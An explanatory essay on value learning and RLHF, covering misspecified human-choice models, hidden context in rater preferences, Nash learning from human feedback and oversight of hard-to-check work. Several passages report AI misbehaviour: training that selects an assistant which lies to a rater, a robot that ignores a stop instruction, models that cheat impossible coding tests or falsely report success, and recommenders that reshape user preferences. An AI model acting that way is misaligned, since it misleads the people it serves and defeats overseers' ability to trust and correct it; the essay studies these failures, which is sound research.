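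| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, weaker standard | Any, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often |
| Boltzmann-rational, stronger standard | Only a wrong value of β, the number that measures how rational the person is |
| Perfectly optimal | None, by either standard |

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and enough data to reveal the whole policy. The learner must also know how actions lead to outcomes and how much the person discounts the future.

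The condition in the first row holds under only one of the two accounts of Ruth's dinners. If pizza is better and she is careless, she still picks the better dish most often, so Boltzmann rationality identifies it whatever form her carelessness takes. If soup is better and she is usually tired, she picks the worse dish most often, and Boltzmann rationality wrongly identifies pizza as better.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is slightly below 1. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong γ is not guaranteed to find the best policies, but they expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it is not guaranteed to do so.

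The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Two almost unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds if the learner's model of how actions lead to outcomes is slightly wrong.

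The result about γ follows from the algebra. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For someone who discounts at γ, these additions cancel out over time and don't change behaviour, so the learner cannot tell whether they are there. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.96 but the person's real γ is 0.95. Discounted at 0.95, the learner's additions no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the learned reward contains a spurious bonus of 10.

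This worst case arises only if the learner might return a function with such a large Φ. Most learners favour simpler functions. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out the troublesome functions in advance could avoid the problem, provided the true function is not among them.

Their other main theorem covers any planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward function, which includes the Boltzmann model. For any such planner, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a bad inference. Suppose Ruth picks pizza on 50.1% of evenings. With β = 1, this implies that pizza is better by 0.004, but an unlucky sample showing 49.9% would imply that soup is better by 0.004. The rankings are opposite, so the distance is 1. Yet if these rewards are on the right scale, the regret is only 0.004 an evening. The theorem is alarming only if someone with a strong preference might still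 choose almost evenly, as Ruth would if she cared a lot but chose very carelessly.

### Average errors and worst cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters, let the learner choose the parameters that make the data most probable, and measure the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

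Hong and colleagues' negative theorem assumes that actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, there is a possible true person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the parameters inferred for that person are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so a person who steered at 10.00 degrees in the data would almost never steer at 10.01. They point out that real people don't behave this way.

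Their positive theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters vary. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where the divergence is zero for a perfect model. Halving the error in the model halves the bound, so research on human psychology would reliably pay off.

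The bound gets weaker as c gets smaller. For a choice between two dishes under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first dish. If the rewards can differ by at most 1, c is about 0.197 and 2/c is about 10. If they can differ by up to 5, c is about 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. The guarantee is weakest where people choose almost the same way every time. It disappears if Ruth chooses by smell when she is tired and always picks soup when she is rested, because making soup slightly better or worse would not change her choices, so the curvature would be zero.

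Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the person's data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not cause large reward errors in simple grid worlds or in the game Lunar Lander, including with data from real players. I don't think the two sets of theorems contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues bound an average under a condition on the person, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function the learner might return.

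### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) works out what RLHF does when raters have seen only part of what happened. It assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs about what happened, which are based on what they saw, and that the training algorithm treats them as if they had seen everything.

Suppose Ruth can't taste how much salt is in her soup and judges each dinner by what the assistant tells her.

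| What the assistant does | True value | Ruth's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders low-salt soup and doesn't mention the salt | 5 | 3 |
| Orders low-salt soup and sends ten messages about it | 4 | 4 |
| Orders salty soup and calls it low-salt | 2 | 6 |

Training on her ratings selects the last row, with a regret of 3. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the system makes its work look better than it is. If the assistant couldn't lie, training would select the ten messages, which annoy her and reduce the real value by 1. This is *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to correct an underestimate.

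They prove that one or both must occur whenever this kind of training prefers a policy that is worse than the best one. The proof starts from the fact that Ruth's estimate equals the true value, plus whatever she overestimates, minus whatever she underestimates. If a policy has a lower true value than the best one but an estimate at least as high, it must involve more overestimation or less underestimation.

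More raters who see the same things would not help, since they would share the false belief. Designers who know what raters can see and what raters infer from it can sometimes recover the true values, up to a constant. In other cases, several reward functions remain compatible with all possible ratings.

### A slightly wrong reward with a severe effect

A small error in the reward can also have a disproportionately large effect because of how the environment moves between states. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0. From there the system can try to reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, which leads to a final state with a large reward, M. The system then returns to the common state.

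Let M be 100, and suppose that each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1/100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two states. The total reward for a cycle is 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the people who supply the reward function like to see progress, so they give the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this function, the full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 a step, so the system stays there permanently. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible average, and the regret is about 1.97 a step.

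An error smaller than 5 would also cause the failure. Staying becomes better once the mistaken reward exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99, so a reward of 0.9 would do no harm even though it is almost as wrong as a reward of 1. Whether an error does harm also depends on the environment. If one attempt in 10 succeeded, a cycle would take 12 steps and earn 8.75 a step under the mistaken function, so a reward of 5 for the intermediate state would be harmless.

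Van Roy reports a general theorem for this example. It applies when the mistaken reward mixes the true reward with the long-run value of being in a state, and the share of long-run value never falls below some fixed amount. However small that amount is, the best policy for the mistaken reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

People choose partly by what they expect to happen next. Van Roy describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. The trained system stopped at the top of the ladder. He attributes this to people preferring clips that made progress towards the key, while the choice model assumed that they were judging only the rewards within each clip.

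### Telling harmless falsehoods from dangerous ones

We learn little about how much harm an assumption does from how false it is. We learn more by finding the point at which the system's decision changes and checking whether the truth could plausibly be past that point. If experiments put a person's error rate between 5% and 15%, treating her as faultless is harmless in the off-switch example, where the threshold is one third, but dangerous for the more confident robot, whose threshold of 9.5% is within that range.

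What fails also depends on how the system uses the inferred reward. A wrong β preserves the ranking of policies, so it is harmless to a system that only picks the best one. RLHF weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the scale of the reward matters. In the earlier example, a reward difference of 1.10 led the chatbot to give the preferred answer 90% of the time. If a wrong β doubled that difference, the chatbot would give that answer almost 99% of the time.

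An error is worse if it also disables whatever would have corrected it. Carey's sign error makes the robot choose the harmful plan and then ignore the instruction to stop. Assuming that people know what they want leads the system to the wrong goal and stops it from asking questions that might have revealed the mistake. A wrong guess about Ruth's favourite soup can still be corrected if she sees each order before the assistant pays.

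Checking whether the assumed model predicts behaviour well is not enough. Carey discusses a proposal in which the robot obeys the person for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if its model has predicted her instructions accurately. He imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts every instruction correctly, passes the trial and then always performs the bad action.

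A low average error is also not enough if the system can choose where to act, because a stronger system can search more widely for options whose reward it has overestimated. The bound Hong and colleagues prove covers the situations in which the person acted, and a system may end up in very different ones.

Stress tests also cover only the violations researchers thought to include, and they cannot show which simulated person is most like the real one.

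## Replacing a strong assumption with a weaker one

When a stress test shows that an assumption can do harm, the natural response is to weaken it. Researchers have tried to drop four assumptions behind ordinary value learning: that the designer knows how people err, that one reward function fits every rater, that preferences are transitive, and that each person already has a finished reward function. Each time, they had to make another assumption instead.

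### Learning a person's biases

Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes the planner and infers only the reward function. Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to learn both in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they misjudged how long the work takes. A system that assumes the student overvalues the near future might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

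The experiments simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly and five had biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or misjudging how often a move would go wrong. Another six planned in the same six ways but chose their moves with Boltzmann noise.

The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. After training it, the researchers could also use it to infer a reward function from an observed policy by holding the map fixed and adjusting the reward function until the network's output matched that policy.

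Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They needed a further assumption to separate rewards from biases, and they tried two.

- **Some rewards are known.** They trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

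Ruth's assistant could use the first method if it sometimes knew which dish was better. Suppose she chooses between a fresh soup and a slightly burnt one, and the burnt one smells stronger. If she takes the burnt soup only when she is tired, the assistant can learn that she chooses by smell when tired, and then discount the pizzas she ordered on tired evenings. This works only if she chooses between pizza and soup in the same way as between two soups.

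The results below show how much reward the system earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all 12 people | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes the person is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
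| Network, learns the planner, assumes near-optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes the person is optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed, because a neural network only approximates planning, and they judge that this loses more than learning the biases gains. The results for the perfect planner support that judgment, since the exact method earned 98% and the learned ones 87 to 89%, but the average results do not, because the exact method failed almost completely on some of the noisy people. The fairest comparison would be with an exact planner that allowed for noise, but the paper reports no result for one.

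The second method depends heavily on its starting point. When the researchers skipped the training on a perfect planner, the reward fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves on new grids, compared with 62 to 64% for the two learned methods in the table. A system can therefore predict people well while learning almost nothing about what they want, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem.

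No real people took part, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest also inferring a person's beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) is about raters' beliefs.

A good model of someone's weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. In Gorman and Armstrong's video simulation, a recommender that started with a model of only users' weaknesses exploited them from the first day. One that started with only their preferences did less harm, although the harm grew as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. But their recommenders were built to maximise viewing, so the result is a good reason to keep a model of Ruth's behaviour on tired evenings from a company that profits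 from her orders, but a weaker reason to keep it from an assistant built to serve her.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose 70% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 10. If each rater picks the answer they value more, A wins 70% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns A a reward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. But the mean value of A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the mean value of B is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If the target is mean value, a chatbot loses 2.3 each time it gives answer A instead of B.

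*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a lot.

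Income is an example of what the paper calls *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity, mood and interpretation of the instructions can also be hidden context.

The reward model still has to give each answer one number, and calculus shows what that number tracks. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for each answer A,

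sum of σ(r(A) − r(b)) = sum of P(A preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other answers b. An answer's predicted wins must therefore equal its actual wins, and since predicted wins rise with reward, the rewards put the answers in order of their average win rates. Ranking candidates in this way is a well-known voting rule, the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning follows it whatever the hidden context is.

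Under Borda count, adding new answers can change which of two existing answers gets the higher reward, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Suppose the example had two more answers, C and D. The 70% rank the four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the 30% rank them B, D, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons, but B wins 30% against A and 100% against each of the others, an average of about 77%, so B now gets the higher reward. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters, drawn from the majority, falsely ranked B last, A would come first again.

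Even when raters disagree, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by mean value if each rater's value for an answer is the answer's mean value plus independent noise, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The pooling example violates this condition because opinions about B vary far more than opinions about A.

No algorithm can tell from comparisons alone which answer in that example has the higher mean value. If the 30% valued B at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but B's mean value would be 0.3 and A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result in general.

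Their own method, distributional preference learning, has a more modest purpose, which is to detect hidden context. It drops the assumption that an answer has one value and gives each answer a range of values. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. Developers then fit the model by maximum likelihood, as before. An answer that sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones gets a large spread. Another version, which the paper calls categorical, gives each answer a probability for every value on a fixed list.

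Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The data given to the models did not mark which was which. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in value that an answer's text explained. For the first version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture scored lowest with both versions, but no single cut-off would identify a mixed dataset, because 0.53 was the first version's result on the mixture and the categorical version's result on the harmlessness data alone.

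They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The distributional models did so for 31% and 32%. But when the researchers scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its range, which penalises answers that people disagree about, these rates fell to 20% and 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not measure the behaviour of chatbots trained on these reward models.

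The new assumption is weaker than the old one but still false for pooled raters. The formula treats the values of A and B as independent, as if one rater judged A and another judged B. With the true values from the pooling example, independent draws would make A win 59.5% of comparisons, but A wins 70%. In the version with normal distributions, the answer with the lower mean cannot win more than half the time, so any model that fits the data must still rank A above B.

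Scoring by the bottom of the range makes things worse here. The true standard deviations are about 0.46 for A and 4.58 for B, so under a normal distribution the 1st percentile is about −0.4 for A and −7.7 for B. This caution helps when the disputed answer explains how to do something dangerous, but here it would hurt the students who need to hear about the grant.

Developers could instead ask raters for numerical ratings. Fitting a model to these ratings by least squares recovers the mean values, 0.7 and 3.0. This works only if everyone uses the same scale honestly, and someone who wanted more influence could report larger numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

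### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The fitted rewards make the raters look indifferent, although they clearly prefer one answer in every pair. Training a chatbot on these rewards would not push it away from the reference model's mix of answers.

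Researchers dispute how often one person's preferences form a cycle, but a group's easily can. If each third of a group held a different one of Ruth's three rankings of pizza, soup and curry, the group's preferences would form the same cycle, even though every member was consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the assumption of transitivity a decisive disadvantage of the usual choice models.

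*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward function with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The probabilities of preferring the first answer and preferring the second must add up to 1, but the model can otherwise give any pair any probability, so it can represent a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

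Without rewards there is nothing to maximise in the usual sense. The method looks instead for the policy π with the best worst-case win rate:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

In this game, two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a solution exists. Because the game is symmetric, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time on average.

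For the cycle, the equilibrium takes only a few lines.

1. If the chatbot always answers A, a rival can always answer C and win 75% of the time. Always answering B or always answering C fails in the same way.
2. So let the chatbot answer A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always answers A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.75b + 0.25c. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equals 0.5 + 0.25(b − c).
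3. By the same calculation, a rival that always answers B wins with probability 0.5 + 0.25(c − a), and one that always answers C with probability 0.5 + 0.25(a − b).
4. None of these may exceed one half, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. All three probabilities must be equal, and each is 1/3.

Finding the equilibrium by training is harder. If the chatbot always learned the best reply to its previous policy, it would cycle from A to C to B and back to A forever. Munos and colleagues therefore compare its answers with those of an opponent that blends the current policy with the original one, and use the predicted preference as the reward. They prove that this procedure converges to the equilibrium of a game that also penalises moving away from the original policy. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities and, according to the survey, the analysis treats the preference model as known.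 Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise text with practical versions of the method, but a language model judged the summaries, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

Munos and colleagues think the equilibrium reflects a divided public better than a reward function does. In their example, each of three groups cares about only one pair of answers, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up about 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, one answer has the highest Bradley-Terry reward by a small margin, and a policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time. A small change in the group sizes would make the policy switch to another answer. The equilibrium gives the three answers about 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these shares change gradually with the group sizes. The difference is smaller in practice because developers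 penalise large moves away from the reference model. A user who asks only once also still gets only one answer from the mixture.

Nash learning does not account for strength of preference. In the pooling example, A beats B 70% of the time, so the equilibrium is to answer A every time, even though B has the higher mean value.

It also has more to learn. A reward function for 100 answers needs 100 numbers, but a table of preferences needs one for each of the 4,950 pairs. A bilinear model is a compromise between the two. It gives each answer a short list of numbers and calculates a preference by multiplying numbers from the two lists. For the cycle, place A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, one unit away from it, and let

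P(A preferred to B) = σ( k × (x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B)) )

With k at about 1.27, this gives 75% for all three preferences in the cycle, using only two coordinates for each answer. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies bilinear preferences of this kind. But any such model restricts the possible preferences, so the designer gives up some of the freedom gained by dropping transitivity.

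### Building a utility function from partial preferences

A distributional model and a preference model both take people's choices as given but summarise them differently. Armstrong questions the more basic assumption that a person has a finished utility function. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* describes human preferences as often contradictory, changeable, manipulable and "underdefined in the exotic worlds that AIs could produce". He therefore proposes to construct a utility function for a person instead of discovering one.

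1. Collect *partial preferences*. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as Ruth's thought that pizza would taste better than soup, and has a weight for how strongly she feels it. The system can ask short hypothetical questions to bring them out, but long ones might create the preferences they ask about.
2. Work out what the concepts in these thoughts refer to, for example which foods Ruth's idea of "healthy" covers.
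3. Use machine learning to group similar preferences and extend them to situations she has never considered.
4. Combine them, according to their weights, into one utility function.
5. Change the weights to reflect her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, and combine everything again.
6. Check the result for disasters that the earlier steps might have missed.

Armstrong looks for partial preferences in a person's mental models rather than in their behaviour, so the theorem about behaviour does not rule out his method. The method still needs a normative assumption, that those thoughts are what the person wants. This replaces the assumption that the person has a complete utility function.

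His post *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a formula for the fourth step. If a partial preference ranks H above G with weight w, it pulls the difference in utility between them towards w. For preferences that each compare two outcomes, the method picks the utility function U that minimises

sum of ( w − (U(H) − U(G)) )²

Suppose Ruth prefers pizza to soup for its taste (weight 2), soup to curry for her digestion (weight 2) and curry to pizza for variety (weight 1). These preferences form a cycle, but the formula still ranks the foods, with pizza 1/3 above soup and soup 1/3 above curry. Now suppose she also wishes she cared less about taste, and this reduces the first weight to 0.5. Soup is now ranked first, 2/3 above pizza, and pizza is 1/6 above curry. Her wish has changed the order, as one might hope, but the formula does not determine how much the wish should reduce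 the weight.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the whole procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and dislikes seeing them carried away on a conveyor belt. The robot had no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else, so the method gave these two groups the same average utility. As a result, it rated some positions on the belt as good, though intuitively none of them should be. The mistake disappeared later because Armstrong had also given the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. A person might not have the right meta-preference to correct such a mistake.

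A commenter raised the related problem that a model of someone's preferences based on their answers to questions inherits faults in those answers that the person doesn't know about. One such fault is trouble using the same scale for both tiny and enormous differences in value.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner likes the agenda more than most proposals but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. He points to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before much larger models with far fewer designed parts did better. He also compares the agenda to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He argues that researchers don't yet know much about the materials of value learning, and that learning more about them could change which design is best.

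The step with meta-preferences worries him most. People often describe how to reason in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them, so extra layers of such reasoning make him trust a system less.

The description of the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* confirms how much is left to the designers. They have to supply the assumptions, the definitions, and the methods for learning and combining preferences.

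Steiner does not think scale alone is enough. He argues that a model trained only to predict people will tend towards a more detailed description of them than the one in which human values appear. For instance, it might track a person's organs and cells, whereas the person cares about being healthy. These descriptions can agree today but diverge later, if someone could stay healthy by becoming a cyborg.

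In the comments on his post, one reader argued that the problem is mainly one of generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The system could find every reasonable way to extend a person's values, construct cases where these extensions disagree, and ask the person about those cases. The reply was that people give careless and contradictory answers about situations far from their own lives, which are the situations where the system would most need their help.

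The short version of the agenda drew a similar objection, that general methods work better on cat pictures than anything designed specially for cats. The reply was that such methods might learn how people understand one another, given the right data, but that this would not settle what people want where their preferences are underdefined. This seems a fair way to divide the problem. Steiner's objection is strong against hand-designing the steps that extract preferences, because the system can learn those from human judgements. Where people have no settled preference, the data contain no answer, and someone has to choose a rule for extending the preferences they do have. Armstrong later worked on the more general problem of how to extend a concept sensibly when the world turns out to be different, as physicists did with "mass" after special relativity. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart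 Armstrong* (2022) describes this work.

Armstrong's proposal drops the claim that people have a utility function, but the system still ends up maximising one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes the claim that people have a utility function from the claim that an AI system should maximise one, and rejects both.

### What a weaker assumption costs

Suppose the assistant has watched Ruth choose between two dishes on nine evenings. She was rested on three evenings and tired on six. When rested, she picks the better dish with probability 0.8. The designer could assume that tiredness makes no difference and follow the majority of all nine choices, or assume only that her rested choices are a good guide and follow the majority of those three. The table shows how often each rule finds the better dish.

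| | Tired choices are right 70% of the time | Tired choices are right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Count every evening | 94% | 40% |
| Count only rested evenings | 90% | 90% |

If tiredness hardly affects Ruth's choices, the stronger assumption works better because it uses three times as much data. If tiredness usually leads her to choose the wrong dish, the stronger assumption does worse than a coin toss. The weaker assumption does four percentage points worse in the first case and fifty better in the second, so it is the better choice unless the designer is very confident that the first case holds.

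With more data, the weaker assumption loses less accuracy by ignoring the tired evenings. Over ninety evenings with the same proportions of rested and tired ones, counting only the rested evenings finds the better dish more than 99.9% of the time, while counting every evening finds it only about a fifth of the time if her tired choices are usually wrong.

But some drawbacks of the weaker assumptions remain however much data the designer collects. A million more comparisons would not reveal whether the minority values B at 1 or at 10. Nash learning guarantees only that people won't prefer another policy on average, so all the answers could still be bad. Armstrong has no proof that Ruth would accept the utility function built for her. To learn more, a designer has to assume more or find a different kind of evidence, such as numerical ratings or tasks with known right answers.

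## Preferences about systems that exceed human judgement

Numerical ratings and tasks with known answers can make up for a weak assumption only if somebody can give the rating or knows the answer. Ruth can do both for pizza and soup. Suppose her assistant becomes far more capable and proposes a twenty-year diet that takes account of her genes and gut bacteria. She can taste the food, but neither she nor her doctor can tell whether the plan is good.

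This case combines four problems. Nobody can tell whether the plan is good. There is also no independent answer to test assumptions about Ruth's or her doctor's judgement against. If developers trained the assistant on people's approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Finally, Ruth may have no settled preference about life on such a diet, or may get one from the assistant.

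### Outputs that people cannot check

Sometimes people could check a system's work, but only at great expense. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the example of a language model that writes long legal contracts. A lawyer could read every clause, but developers can't pay for that each time they need a training label. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry about a harder case, in which people can't tell whether a system's answer is good or whether its explanation is valid.

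A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, for instance, though they can't say exactly how. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) deals with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding whether the next generation of AI is safe when AI agents have done much of the research. This requires judging how much a test on a weaker model, or in an artificial setting, reveals about a system that nobody has deployed yet.

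### No independent answers

Stress tests with invented people work because the researcher chose the reward function and can calculate the regret. When a real person chooses an ordinary dinner, the researcher can at least compare the choices they make when tired with those they make when rested, but no better set of answers exists for checking their choices about the twenty-year diet.

Scientists have often made progress despite poor judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention the ether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. They gave it up after experiments and a better theory showed they had to. But this kind of correction takes repeated attempts, and developers who wrongly conclude that a very powerful system is safe may not get a second one.

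More evidence helps only to the extent that it is independent. Suppose developers start with even odds that a system is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Ten research papers then report reassuring results, each three times as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and would succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than a single paper, so the odds are only 3 to 1 and there is still a 25% probability that the system is scheming.

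Adding more judges has the same problem. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, describes human biases as highly correlated across time and judges. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a companion list, includes limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error.

### Errors that survive review

Training on human approval changes which errors a system makes. Suppose a system's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes the errors they catch.

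| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

The system now makes about 17 errors instead of 100, but reviewers find only about 2 of them. If they believe they still catch 74%, they will estimate that the work contains about 3 errors.

This is a mild case, because training only removes errors. But training on approval can also make a subtle error more common if the error makes the work look more impressive. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar failure in Go. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger player. A human judge whose ability stays the same while the system improves is like the weaker opponent.

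Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may miss an AI system's errors. Some of these errors will be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher probably wouldn't make. Agents can also produce more research than reviewers can read carefully, and may use concepts that no person understands.

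Human researchers also want approval and make mistakes that reviewers miss, so Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the problem will be worse for AI systems. They base this claim on how training works and do not measure it. They do cite developers' figures for two models that were at the frontier at the time. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that training leaves some dishonest behaviour in place, but not that this behaviour has become hard to detect. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

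### Preferences that are unsettled or that the system shapes

A judge who never made a factual mistake would solve all the problems described so far, but she couldn't report Ruth's preference about the diet if Ruth didn't have one.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even if the probabilities are identical. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as preferences about outcomes that nobody has experienced are likely to be. Asking Ruth to choose between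 two twenty-year diets could therefore create the preference that the assistant meant to measure.

A system can also gain by changing what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Carroll and colleagues formalised this in 2022 for recommender systems, which have an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In 2024 they extended the analysis to *dynamic reward* Markov decision processes, in which the reward function can change and the system can influence how it changes.

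Suppose soup is worth 5 an evening to Ruth. A salty snack is worth 1 to her today, but after ten evenings of eating it she would value it at 8. The assistant is planning what she will eat for 100 evenings.

| | Total by her ratings at the time | Total by her tastes today |
|---|---|---|
| Serve soup every evening | 500 | 500 |
| Serve the snack every evening | 10 × 1 + 90 × 8 = 730 | 100 |

An assistant that maximises her ratings serves the snack, and one that sticks to her present tastes serves soup. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption about which changes of taste are legitimate, as in Armstrong's examples of heroin and strawberries. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises personalised assistants for sticking to a user's current preferences and so failing to account for changes in the user or in society.

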